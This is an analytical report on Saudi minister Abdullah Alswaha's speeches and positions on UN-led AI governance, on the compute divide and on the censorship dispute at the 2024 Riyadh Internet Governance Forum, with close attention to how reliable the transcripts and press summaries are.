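# Abdullah Alswaha on global AI governance, the UN and multilateral forums

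## Who is Abdullah Alswaha, and where does the UN discuss AI?

Abdullah bin Amer Alswaha has been Saudi Arabia's Minister of Communications and Information Technology since 23 April 2017. His ministry is responsible for the Kingdom's telecoms and computing infrastructure and the workforce behind it, as part of Vision 2030, the national programme to make the economy less dependent on oil. He also speaks regularly for Saudi Arabia in United Nations discussions of artificial intelligence, where he argues that most countries are about to be left out of the technology.

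Alswaha has degrees in electrical engineering and computer science. He joined the Saudi arm of Cisco, the American network equipment maker, in 2005 and became its managing director in May 2016, less than a year before he entered the cabinet. He has also chaired the Saudi Space Agency since May 2021. His engineering background shows in how he talks about policy. In December 2024 he spoke in Riyadh at the opening of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's yearly meeting on internet policy. According to the IGF's live captions, published as *IGF 2024- Day 1- Opening Ceremony* (2024), he explained the word "governance" using the governor on a steam engine, the part that keeps the engine's power in balance.

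### Who speaks for Saudi Arabia on AI

Other Saudi officials also talk about AI abroad, and AI governance in the narrow sense is the responsibility of the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), a state body separate from Alswaha's ministry. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, coordinates radio spectrum and satellite orbits and sets technical standards. Its programme note for a July 2026 session, *The Future of AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026), describes SDAIA as the leader of the Kingdom's national AI strategy and governance efforts. Abdullah Alghamdi is SDAIA's president. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs its board, as the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat noted in *SDAIA President Highlights Saudi Leadership in Responsible AI Governance During Geneva Meetings*.

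Alswaha's ministry is more involved with hardware. At the start of September 2026, Asharq Al-Awsat reported that the ministry would work on AI infrastructure with HUMAIN, the AI company that the Crown Prince launched (*Saudi Communications Ministry, HUMAIN Sign Agreement to Strengthen Kingdom's AI Infrastructure*, 2026). But the division of work between the ministry and SDAIA is loose. Alswaha's speeches go well into ethics and international rules, which are formally SDAIA's field.

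Abdulaziz Alwasil is Saudi Arabia's ambassador to the UN in New York, and Abdulmohsen bin Khothaila is its ambassador in Geneva. They deliver many of the formal statements, sometimes on behalf of a group of states.

Alswaha made most of his statements on international AI policy in four speeches, given in Riyadh in December 2024, Geneva in July 2025, New York in December 2025 and Geneva again in July 2026. Others represented Saudi Arabia at several events in that period. Alghamdi spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia leads AI governance on global stage*, 2025). SDAIA and its partners organised the AI governance event that Saudi Arabia co-hosted with Kenya during the General Assembly of September 2025 (Middle East AI News, *Saudi Arabia to host high-level UN AI governance event*). SDAIA also took part in the April 2026 session of the UN Commission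 on Science and Technology for Development (Asharq Al-Awsat, *SDAIA Showcases Saudi Arabia's AI Governance Model at UN Session in Geneva*).

In June 2026, Alwasil told the General Assembly, on behalf of Saudi Arabia and the Arab Group, that member states should play a central role in any future arrangements for governing AI. This is the statement most easily misattributed to Alswaha, but Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, on Behalf of the Arab Group, Stresses Shared International Responsibility*, which carries the Saudi Press Agency's text, identifies Alwasil as the speaker. The UAE Mission to the UN (2026) aligned itself with the statement, which confirms from outside the Kingdom that it was a joint Arab position. The statement is good evidence of what Saudi Arabia will endorse, but weaker evidence of what Alswaha would choose to stress.

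Alswaha led the Saudi delegation to Geneva in July 2026 for the first UN meeting on AI governance open to every member state. In *Saudi Arabia to Participate with Ministerial Delegation in Global AI Governance Dialogue* (2026), the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology named him as head of the delegation and listed Alghamdi, Khothaila and Latifa Al-Abdulkarim as members. Al-Abdulkarim sits in the Shura Council, the Kingdom's appointed consultative assembly, and on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI.

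Alswaha and Alghamdi each held meetings in Geneva, so a remark from "the Saudi delegation" that week could have come from either of them. Alswaha met ministers from Qatar, Pakistan, Costa Rica and Barbados to discuss partnerships in AI and digital infrastructure, and Alghamdi attended, according to the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Communications Minister Holds Bilateral Meetings in Geneva to Strengthen Partnerships in AI* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Alghamdi also held his own meetings with the head of the International Labour Organization, a World Bank vice president and Germany's digital minister, and spoke in Geneva about risk-management tools and accountability.

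### How the UN forums fit together

The oldest of the forums is the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. The United Nations' *General Assembly Speakers Push to Close Digital Divides* describes it as an evolving platform rather than a single event. Governments set its goals, mainly to bring people online and use digital technology for development, and review them at long intervals. The twenty-year review, or WSIS+20, ended on 17 December 2025, when the General Assembly adopted an outcome document by consensus. According to IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-level Meeting on WSIS+20*, the next full review is due in 2035.

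The IGF grew out of the Tunis summit and has met every year since 2006. It has no power to make rules, but participants debate, compare experience and sometimes agree on non-binding recommendations. At the opening of the Riyadh meeting, UN Under-Secretary-General Junhua Li said that 174 national, regional and youth forums had formed around the IGF.

WSIS reviews and the IGF also reflect two different ideas of who should take part. A process is multilateral when governments decide among themselves, as when they adopt a General Assembly resolution. It is multistakeholder when companies, engineers, academics and civil society groups take part alongside governments, as at the IGF. States disagree over which approach to use. At the WSIS+20 meeting, Germany defended the multistakeholder model and warned against state-controlled approaches, while Russia called the present model of internet governance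 unjust and wanted management under international organisations such as the UN. Digital Watch, a digital-policy observatory, recorded both positions in *Morning session* (2025).

AI entered this system in earnest with the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in September 2024 as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. The Compact is a political commitment, not a treaty. In his video message to the Riyadh forum, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called it the first truly universal agreement on the international governance of AI. The Compact kept the IGF as the main multistakeholder venue for internet issues and committed governments to create two new bodies for AI, one to assess the science and one to host the political discussion.

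The General Assembly settled the design of both in resolution 79/325 in August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the membership of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI at 40 people, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. The Secretary-General recommends the members and the Assembly appoints them. The Panel's main product is an annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a risk but cannot tell governments what to do about it. More than 2,600 people applied for the first Panel, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Its co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine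 journalist Maria Ressa.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political half. It meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, and the Panel presents its report there. The resolution describes the Dialogue's role in modest terms: "discuss", "share" and "facilitate". Two ambassadors, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, chair each session and write a summary, which is the formal output. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue may address military AI.

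When he opened the first session, Guterres said that the Compact gave the mandate, the Panel supplies the evidence, and the Dialogue "must now give the world direction" (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). The resolution does not go that far. Countries can take part in the Dialogue without taking on any new obligations, and there is still no UN treaty on AI. Turkey's president was still calling for one in September 2026 (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026).

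The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. ITU coordinated its secretariat with UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, which also works on the ethics of AI. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and over 3,000 participants, including more than 60 ministers. Guterres and Brookings's *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* both describe all 193 member states as taking part, but that is the number entitled to attend.

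The session mixed the two models. Digital Watch explained in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* (2026) that companies, universities and civil society groups could register, but individuals acting only for themselves could not. Alswaha spoke in a separate segment for ministers. ITU reported that, in the written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to acquire skills and computing power. Most of the other groups put safety first. A minister who talks mainly about unequal access to AI is therefore closer to the priorities of other governments than to those of the researchers and campaigners at the meeting.

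The two-day meeting produced a list of four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network reproduced in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. One is that persistent divides in computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Alswaha says much the same, but so did many other speakers, and the co-chairs don't attribute the point to anyone in particular.

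The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea will co-chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 (United Nations, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). It could carry more weight than the first. Resolution 79/325 instructs its co-chairs to hold consultations among governments and to "agree on common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. Other stakeholders may contribute, but the agreement is between governments. The result feeds into a review of the Global Digital Compact in the General Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form.

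### The sources for what he said

The English sources at hand for Alswaha's main speeches are captions, machine transcripts and press summaries, not polished official texts. Each type of source has different kinds of errors.

The Internet Governance Forum posts live captions of Alswaha's Riyadh speech, with a warning that they should not be treated as an authoritative record. He seems to have spoken in English, so the captions follow his own words closely, but they get some names and numbers wrong. The International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE) becomes "the eye care centre". An ancient irrigation device, presumably the *saqiya*, a geared water wheel, becomes "a SDAIA", which is the name of the AI authority. He also appears to warn that AI will leave "77.5 billion" people behind, just after saying that the world's population is 8.2 billion. He probably said seven, or seven and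 a half, billion. His argument is still clear despite these errors, but any single figure from the speech needs checking against the sentences around it.

United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a transcript made by speech-recognition software, covers Alswaha's remarks in Geneva in July 2026 and carries a notice that it is not an official record. He opened with a verse of the Koran, and the English reads like an interpreter's, so the software most likely transcribed an interpreter's English rather than his Arabic. The transcript also wrongly gives his surname as "Al-Zawahiri". United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025) is a similar machine transcript of his December 2025 speech in New York, with a similar warning. Digital Watch's report provides a second account of that speech.

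Saudi official and press reports read more smoothly but follow the speeches less closely. Many are based on text from the Saudi Press Agency, the state news service, which paraphrases at length and praises the leadership. Its report on the July 2025 speech, published in Alriyadh Daily, credits the Crown Prince's vision with having made the Kingdom a global leader in AI, and says Alswaha warned of an "existential gap" in access to AI. Arab News, in *Saudi communications minister urges decisive action, global cooperation to address AI divide*, prints the sentence about the gap word for word and attributes it to the agency, so the two newspapers amount to one source here. Press reports can also get simple facts wrong. The Saudi Gazette (2025) placed the December 2025 General Assembly meeting in Riyadh, when it was in New York.

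The Saudi government's summary of Alswaha's July 2026 speech differs considerably from the UN transcript. In the transcript, Alswaha says that two countries hold 90% of the world's compute, and he asks the room to declare AI an "existential necessity". The Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Saudi Arabia Calls for Global Partnership to Bridge AI Gaps, Benefit Humanity* (2026) omits the 90% figure and refers only to "a limited number of countries". It also reports that he called for access to AI as a human right, a phrase that does not appear in the transcript of his remarks. The transcript also lacks the summary's passages on Arabic-world language models and on the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that Saudi Arabia helped to found.

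There may be an innocent explanation. Speaking slots were short, the chair had just cut off the minister before him, and the ministry may have worked from a longer prepared text. The interpreter or the software may also have missed some of the Arabic. The phrase "human right" is the ministry's account of his position. It is good evidence of what the Saudi government wants on the record, but not reliable enough to quote as something he said in the hall.

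## What does Alswaha want from global AI governance?

Alswaha wants international governance to spread AI as well as restrain it. Above all, he wants more countries to have compute, the processing power in chips and data centres that developers need to train and run AI models. He made this case at length in Riyadh on 16 December 2024 and has since repeated it in shorter speeches, with larger numbers and more urgent language.

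### The argument in Riyadh

Alswaha began by recalling the previous year's Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in Kyoto, where an expert told him that internet governance was complicated and that the forum might not matter much to the WSIS process in future. According to the IGF captions, he answered with the examples of a steam-engine governor and an irrigation device that shares out water. He is mostly asking who gets access to AI, whereas most people who talk about AI governance mean limits on what companies may build or how others may use it.

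Alswaha then compared incomes by dividing the world's 8.2 billion people into 1.3 billion in the Global North and 6.9 billion in the Global South, a loose name for developing countries. The North produces $45 trillion a year and the South $65 trillion, or about $34,600 and $9,400 per person, a ratio of 3.7. He rounded these figures to $35,000 and $10,000, which gave a ratio of 3.5 and slightly understated the gap.

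His internet figures are less reliable. He said that 1.1 billion people in the North, or 91%, are online, but 1.1 billion out of 1.3 billion is 85%. In the South, 4.4 billion are online and 2.5 billion are not. He put the digital economy at 15% of world output and found the same ratio of 3.5 between North and South. His figure for the South seems to be $1,400 a head (the captions garble the number), which is 15% of $9,400. His staff probably applied the global 15% to both regions, in which case the second ratio repeats the first and adds no evidence about the digital economy.

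He said the AI age brings three new divides, in compute, data and algorithms. He explained their importance with the "scaling law", by which more compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) each reduce the "noise" in the result. He compared this to drawing with more crayons.

The law is a pattern that researchers have found by experiment. They often write a model's prediction error as

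error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is a floor that no amount of either can remove. The compute for training grows roughly with N × D, so a developer who wants a bigger model and more data must pay for both in chips and electricity. The exponents α and β are well below one, which means that each further improvement costs more than the last.

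This supports part of what Alswaha says. A country with little compute can't train a leading model, however good its engineers are. But the law describes how to build a model, and most people only need to use one. They can rent access, or download a model that its developer has released. China's industry minister said in Geneva in July 2026 that Chinese open-source models had greatly lowered the cost of adopting AI, according to the United Nations transcript.

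The scaling law also doesn't fit his third divide, the algorithm divide. The law's third ingredient is model size, but he describes this divide as a matter of bias. He worries that an AI system or a data scientist might be "hard coding a guardrail to exclude any of us", which is a reasonable concern, but more compute would not fix it.

Alswaha also cited a projection that a billion people would benefit from AI within five years. That would leave out more than seven billion, or nearly nine people in ten (he said eight). AI has reached individual users faster than he expected. Two years later, more than a billion people already use it, though using AI is not the same as benefiting from it, and a free chatbot falls far short of what he has in mind for poorer countries. His stronger argument now concerns which countries can build AI and set its terms.

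### "AI public infrastructure" and the Riyadh Declaration

His remedy was to move from digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity and payments, to "AI public infrastructure". As an example, he said that a Saudi virtual hospital had delivered 50 million consultations across the region and that robotic heart surgery could in time make up for a worldwide shortage of surgeons. He wanted the new infrastructure to be secure and sustainable, and to respect the sovereignty of the countries that use it.

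He did not explain who would own, pay for or be entitled to use this infrastructure. The most concrete part was a Saudi building programme. The Kingdom would provide land, capital, energy and a "captive market", and work with Google and two American AI chip companies, Groq and SambaNova. He also named the Digital Cooperation Organization and ICAIRE as part of the answer.

He ended by announcing the Riyadh Declaration. The Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Riyadh Declaration* (2024) is "aspirational" and "not legally binding", according to its preamble, and has no list of signatories. Its three subjects are AI, digital identity and online safety, and its only deadline is for everyone to have access to a secure digital ID by 2030. The AI principles are general promises to "promote", "advance" and "strengthen".

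The Declaration doesn't mention computing power, although Alswaha gave more figures for that divide than for any other. It goes further on oversight than his speech did. It lists realistic false content and discrimination from biased training data among the risks of AI, and it calls an international oversight framework "essential", with shared standards, audits and transparency. It doesn't specify who would conduct the audits or who would be audited.

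The Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Saudi Arabia Announces Riyadh Declaration for Inclusive, Innovative and Impactful AI* (2024) reports that Alswaha also pledged to address unequal access to compute, data and algorithms, to make algorithms fairer and more reliable, and to handle data responsibly. These pledges are statements about Saudi policy, and neither they nor the Declaration obliges anyone, including Saudi Arabia, to share computing capacity with another country.

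### How the message changed

In July 2025, Alswaha warned of an "existential gap" in a speech in Geneva at the 160th anniversary of the ITU. Arab News, drawing on the Saudi Press Agency, reported that he gave three causes: computing power is concentrated in a few regions, many countries have no AI infrastructure, and the Global South has only a limited part in shaping the rules. He had mentioned a "governance divide" only in passing in Riyadh, but in Geneva he presented weak influence over the rules as part of the same problem as weak access to the technology. He called for partnerships under the ITU and said the next ten years would be critical.

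At the General Assembly on 16 December 2025, he returned to the three gaps and offered Saudi answers to two of them. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he said that the world needs another 63 gigawatts of computing and that Saudi Arabia is investing to provide 3 gigawatts, at 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). On data, he said that more than 90% of language models train in a single language that is only the third in the world, presumably meaning English, which ranks third by native speakers. The Saudi response is ALLaM, a model for more than 400 million users in the Arab world. He used the algorithm gap to mean misinformation, which he had not done in Riyadh, and offered no specific remedy for it.

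His ministry's account again differs from the transcript. The Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Alswaha at UNGA* (2025) leaves out the 63 gigawatts, the 3 gigawatts and the price. It begins with him calling the Kingdom's achievements the greatest digital success story of the century, a line that is not in the transcript.

By July 2026, when he spoke at a meeting in Geneva, Alswaha was emphasizing compute over the other two gaps. He said that two countries hold 90% of the world's compute and of its AI intellectual property, and asked whether the UN accepted that future for its more than 190 member states. He also said that Saudi Arabia would reach 6 gigawatts over the next few years, while the world would need more than 80. Two months later he was in Silicon Valley to attract AI companies. Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity,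 capital, market access* (2026) put the Saudi plan at more than 14 gigawatts.

| When and where | World need | Saudi capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Riyadh, December 2024 | A gap of about 63 GW | No figure |
| New York, December 2025 | 63 GW more | 3 GW |
| Geneva, July 2026 | More than 80 GW | 6 GW over the next few years |
| Silicon Valley, September 2026 | No figure reported | Plans for more than 14 GW |

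### Do the figures hold up?

Published estimates support the 90% figure for compute. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the United States about 75% of global AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace likewise places almost three-quarters of advanced AI computing clusters in the United States as of May 2025. The two American shares are close enough that they may come from the same count, and both are more than a year old. But in August 2026, Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* still described advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities as mainly American and Chinese.

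The claim about intellectual property is much weaker. Patents, trade secrets and trained models have no common unit, so it isn't clear what his 90% is a share of. He also cited no source.

Alswaha gave no source or target year for the 63 and 80 gigawatts. He put the gap at 63 gigawatts in December 2024 and again a year later, although companies were building data centres quickly throughout, so he was probably quoting a fixed forecast. The rise to 80 does not show that the shortage is growing, because 63 is a shortfall and 80 seems to be total demand. Gigawatts are only a rough guide to computing power, because they measure electricity and newer chips do more work with the same amount.

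The Saudi figures are mostly plans. HUMAIN, the state-backed AI company, plans to build more than 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to The Washington Post's *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. Semafor's *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* reports that DataVolt, a Saudi developer, expects to spend about $1 billion on a 100-megawatt data centre. At that rate, 6 gigawatts would cost about $60 billion, and $2.5 billion would pay for about 250 megawatts.

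### A human right or a necessity?

The ministry's phrase about access to AI as a human right does not appear in the UN transcript of the Geneva speech. The Saudi daily Okaz printed the phrase in Arabic, *haqqan min huquq al-insan* ("one of the human rights"), but its article follows the ministry's release point by point, so it is not independent evidence of what Alswaha said.

Both versions compare AI with the internet. In the ministry's version, Alswaha says the world should move from treating internet access as a human right to recognising access to AI as one. In the UN transcript, he says "this room" declared the internet an essential necessity ten years ago, failed to deliver it, and must now declare AI an "existential necessity". The Arabic words for "right" (*haqq*) and "necessity" (*darura*) sound nothing alike, so a mishearing is unlikely. Only the original Arabic would show which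 word he used.

The rest of the speech is about shares of compute among member states, which fits "necessity" better than "human right". A necessity is something that states agree to treat as urgent, while a human right belongs to individuals, who can hold their own government to it. If the Kingdom does mean a right, it has not yet said what a person could demand under it, or from whom.

### Safety and frontier risk

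Alswaha talks about safety mostly as fairness and reliability. In Riyadh he asked for algorithms that are "helpful, honest and harmless", a formula that researchers at the American AI company Anthropic made popular. He wanted data to be accessible, accurate and accountable, and he warned against synthetic data that favours one group over another. In each case, the harm he describes is AI excluding or misinforming people. He uses "existential" to refer to countries falling behind, whereas AI safety researchers use it for threats to humanity's survival.

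In his four main speeches, as recorded, Alswaha does not discuss frontier risk, the possibility that the most capable models could help someone carry out a serious attack or escape their developers' control. Nor does he mention testing models before release or slowing their development. The speeches are limited evidence of his overall view because all four were for UN audiences, and he also speaks at investment conferences and to companies.

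Lack of time doesn't fully explain the omission. Like Alswaha, Qatar's communications minister, Mohammed Al Mannai, spoke briefly in the same Geneva session and began with unequal access to computing power and data. But he made safe models his second objective and human rights his third, and he warned that the dangers of insecure models "do not know borders". Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, spoke about AI agents that make their own decisions.

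In September 2026, Finland and Norway launched an appeal on frontier AI. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation. It asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. The foreign ministers of Bahrain and the UAE were among the first 22 signatories. No Saudi leader was, although the list stayed open and Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) counted 26 countries four days later. The Crown Prince or the foreign minister would have decided whether to sign, so the absence is weak evidence of Alswaha's own views.

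The appeal also addresses part of his concern. Its signatories want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries", and access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation for every region. Governments that share his worry about exclusion have discussed both problems together. Jahangir and Hendrix quote Pakistan's foreign minister, who took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI but warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Alswaha could adopt that position without retracting anything he has said.

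### Who gains from the diagnosis?

Alswaha tells the UN that the world is short of compute and that two countries hold nearly all of it. Saudi Arabia has a commercial interest in this argument, because it wants to become the world's third AI hub, after the United States and China, and to sell computing power abroad. DataVolt's planned centre in NEOM, the development zone in the north-west of the country, is entirely for export.

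His reply, in effect, is that everyone can gain. He opened the Geneva speech with a verse of the Koran in which God raises some people above others in rank so that they may serve one another, and he took it to mean that nations should complement each other instead of competing. The economic argument for this is sound, because Saudi Arabia has land, capital and energy, and a small country may do better to rent computing power than to build an expensive data centre. At 11 cents per million tokens, one person's use of 10,000 tokens a day would cost about 40 cents a year. That would be cheap almost anywhere, though he did not say which model the price was for, and a more capable one would cost more.

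The commercial interest is a reason to look harder at the remedy, but it doesn't make the diagnosis wrong, and the compute figure is supported independently of Alswaha. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) warn that a country which adopts foreign frontier AI becomes dependent on the states that control it. Those states can restrict the service or withhold the best capabilities, and the adopting country loses its say over the values embedded in the systems. A Saudi hub would have some value as another supplier, but buyers would still depend on a foreign state. They would also depend on the security of the Gulf, where data centres were repeatedly targeted during the war between the United States and Iran.

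Shortly after Alswaha spoke in Geneva, Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, said there that "access alone is not inclusion." She wanted countries to build their own models, govern their own data and keep a fair share of the value. Chatham House favours "compute coalitions", in which countries pool computing resources and expertise to reduce their dependence on the AI superpowers. Al Olama said that the UAE was investing in AI infrastructure in Africa and South America. This puts the hardware in those regions, though the countries there may not own it.

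Alswaha's proposal could develop in that direction, since he called the infrastructure "public" and promised to respect sovereignty. For that to mean much, Saudi Arabia would have to offer terms, such as a reserved share of capacity for poorer countries, a price they could count on, and a guarantee that they would not lose access over a political dispute. His UN speeches give one price but no such guarantees.

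## Who should write the rules, and what did hosting the UN forum in Riyadh show?

In his opening speech at the IGF in Riyadh, Alswaha said that governance should be both multilateral and multistakeholder. Few governments would object to that in general terms, but they disagree about who should make the final decisions and how freely people may criticise a government that is present. Saudi Arabia's conduct as host of the forum, and then as a negotiator at the UN in 2025 and 2026, helps show where it stands on both questions.

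### The forum and its messages on AI

The forum ran from 15 to 19 December 2024 under the theme "Building Our Multistakeholder Digital Future". Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news service, reported in *HRW condemns 'censorship' at UN internet forum in Riyadh* that the UN counted more than 9,000 participants from 170 countries.

The main written outcome is the Internet Governance Forum's *Riyadh IGF Messages* (2024). The organisers of more than 300 sessions submitted their main points, and the forum's secretariat, which is part of the UN, edited them into a draft and published it for comment on the last day. The text summarises participants' views, and no government negotiated it. The Riyadh Declaration that Alswaha announced, by contrast, was a Saudi statement.

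On AI, the Messages support part of his argument. They describe the AI divide as worsening the older digital divide, and they recommend combining open-source development with regulation to prevent monopolies that limit who can use the technology. They also warn that too much regulation could hold back AI's benefits, but do not treat this as a reason to compromise on ethics, bias or privacy.

Other passages are harder to reconcile with how Saudi Arabia is governed. According to the Messages, AI must uphold human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, and the public should take part in governing it nationally and locally. One message supports training police and security agencies to use AI against crime and terrorism, with members of parliament checking that they respect human rights. Saudi Arabia's Shura Council is appointed, and the country's critics object above all to how it uses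 its counter-terrorism and cybercrime laws.

### Objections to the host

On 12 October 2023, more than 70 digital and human rights organisations asked UN Secretary-General António Guterres to reverse the choice of Saudi Arabia as the forum's host, according to *Online hacks and censorship taint UN Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh* (2024) by ALQST, a London-based Saudi human rights group that joined the request. The organisations argued that civil society could not take part there safely, but the UN kept the venue. On 6 September 2024, more than 40 organisations called on Saudi Arabia to free people it had imprisoned for online speech, and 21 groups repeated the call shortly before the forum in a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2024).

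The best-known case was Mohammad al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher. A court sentenced him to death in July 2023 for critical posts on X and YouTube, where he had ten followers. In September 2024 his sentence became 30 years in prison. Manahel al-Otaibi, a fitness instructor, was serving 11 years for posts supporting women's rights and for photographs of herself without an abaya. Osama Khalid, a doctor who helped run Arabic Wikipedia, was serving 32 years. Campaigners recorded these sentences in December 2024, and some may have changed since.

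The Global Network Initiative, a coalition that works on privacy and free expression in the technology sector, took part in the forum but decided not to attend in person. Its *GNI Statement* (2024) directed much of its criticism at the UN. The group pointed out that the UN contributes little money to the forum, which leaves few countries able to host it, and complained that the secretariat does not disclose which countries apply, how it chooses between them or what the host agrees to. It wanted a human rights assessment of every future host.

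The forum is supposed to rotate among regions, and meeting only in liberal democracies would exclude much of the world, so there is a case for holding it in countries like Saudi Arabia. The organisers in Riyadh also approved a workshop that used Saudi Arabia as a case study in repression, but what happened afterwards weakens the argument for meeting in such countries considerably.

### The session of 18 December

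Human Rights Watch and ALQST ran the workshop, which covered the new UN Convention against Cybercrime and whether it would help governments pursue their critics abroad. Joey Shea, the Saudi Arabia researcher at Human Rights Watch, opened with a moment of silence for people detained over online speech in the Middle East and named several of them.

Lina al-Hathloul, who leads ALQST's advocacy work, spoke by video because she thought it was unsafe to attend. Her family in Saudi Arabia is under a travel ban, and the Saudi authorities had previously detained her sister Loujain, a women's rights activist. The organisers put her name card in front of an empty chair. She said that Saudi counter-terrorism and cybercrime laws define offences in "dangerously vague terms" and that the authorities routinely use them against peaceful activism. The speakers also discussed spyware and the 2018 murder of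 the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

The secretariat posted the video on YouTube, then deleted it on 19 December and took down the transcript, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Censors Criticism of Saudi Arabia at Internet Conference*. On 13 January 2025 it published an edited version without al-Hathloul's remarks on imprisoned Saudis and on the two laws, her point that activists had stayed away out of fear, or the names from the moment of silence. The transcript had the same cuts. An on-screen note attributed the cuts to the forum's code of conduct, which tells speakers to focus on issues "rather than on particular actors", including governments.

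In its first account, published on 23 December, ALQST instead described two sessions as "hacked" and said it suspected the Saudi authorities. In one, run by the digital rights group Access Now, pornography appeared on the Zoom screen just after a speaker mentioned Khashoggi's killing. That looks like a hack, although nobody has identified the culprit. ALQST was wrong about the other session, the Human Rights Watch workshop. The secretariat had already told Human Rights Watch on 22 December that it had removed the material under the code of conduct and that the decision was "non-appealable". ALQST also wrote that the content had been restored, but only the edited version came back.

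The Saudi government's role is harder to establish. Shea told Context that after the workshop, secretariat staff took her to a private room and said the host government had complained about her, over both the workshop and a video in which she discussed al-Ghamdi's case. She said they told her they would revoke her accreditation. Human Rights Watch reported that they said the Saudis had asked for this and that they would have to discuss it with UN headquarters. She ultimately kept her badge. Secretariat staff also confiscated Amnesty International leaflets about al-Otaibi and a detained Angolan TikTok user.

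The secretariat told Human Rights Watch that it works independently and does not take directives from host governments, but it did not deny that the Saudis had made the request. In a public statement, it said that the code keeps discussion "issue-oriented" and the forum neutral. ALQST, however, wrote that the secretariat had confirmed pressure to remove the content. Alswaha's ministry did not answer Context's request for comment.

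The Saudi government therefore probably did complain, but the evidence is Shea's report of what UN officials told her. UN staff made the cuts, and nothing published connects Alswaha personally with the complaint or the editing.

The secretariat's defence is weak, because a rule against discussing particular actors would exclude most of what people say at a conference on internet policy. Alswaha himself named Google and two chip companies in his opening speech. Human Rights Watch says the secretariat left the workshop's Latin American examples alone and cut only references to Saudi Arabia. That may be slightly overstated, since the moment of silence also honoured an Egyptian and an Emirati, but the difference in treatment is still hard to call neutral.

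### What Saudi Arabia asked for in the WSIS+20 review

A year later, governments finished negotiating the WSIS+20 review. In the cover letter to its comments on the zero draft, the first full version of the text, Saudi Arabia (2025) asked that the review stay within its agreed scope and not cite treaties that some member states have not joined.

The attached amendments are mixed in with the original text. A comparison with the United Nations' *Zero Draft* (2025) shows wording that Saudi Arabia added, but not what it wanted to delete.

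Several additions would have strengthened the role of governments. In one, the government proposing them noted "with concerns" that states have not fully carried out the 2005 Tunis agreement on "enhanced cooperation", which was meant to let governments deal with international internet policy on an equal footing. In another, it urged the creation of a "comprehensive multilateral tool" to fill gaps in international telecommunications rules, an ambitious proposal given that it had just asked the review to keep to its existing scope.

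Other additions give more prominence to the ITU, where governments make decisions, although companies can join. They cite the ITU's role in starting the WSIS process and mention its AI for Good summit in the paragraph on the UN's new AI bodies. Saudi Arabia also added two paragraphs on satellites and other non-terrestrial networks. Alswaha chairs the Saudi Space Agency, so these paragraphs may reflect his interests, but the document does not name its drafters.

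The most consequential addition was "in accordance with national law", which Saudi Arabia inserted after "respecting and protecting". Under the draft, states would protect human rights online and refrain from shutdowns, unlawful surveillance and censorship. An international standard is meant to give people something to measure national law against. With the Saudi wording, a government could jail someone for a post under its own cybercrime law and argue that it had met the commitment.

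Saudi Arabia's written amendments did not propose wider access to compute, although Alswaha had been calling for it since Riyadh. The UN General Assembly's final *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) does encourage partnerships that widen access to open AI models, training data and compute, and that help developing countries with high-performance computing. The AI section of the zero draft had no such passage. Saudi diplomats may have supported it during the negotiations.

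### What the outcome decided, and what Saudi Arabia would not accept

The outcome made the IGF a permanent UN forum, with a secretariat in the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. UN officials put the extra cost at about $1.4 million, including six posts, according to the UN transcript. Most of the money is for staff, so the yearly meeting will probably still need a host government that can afford it.

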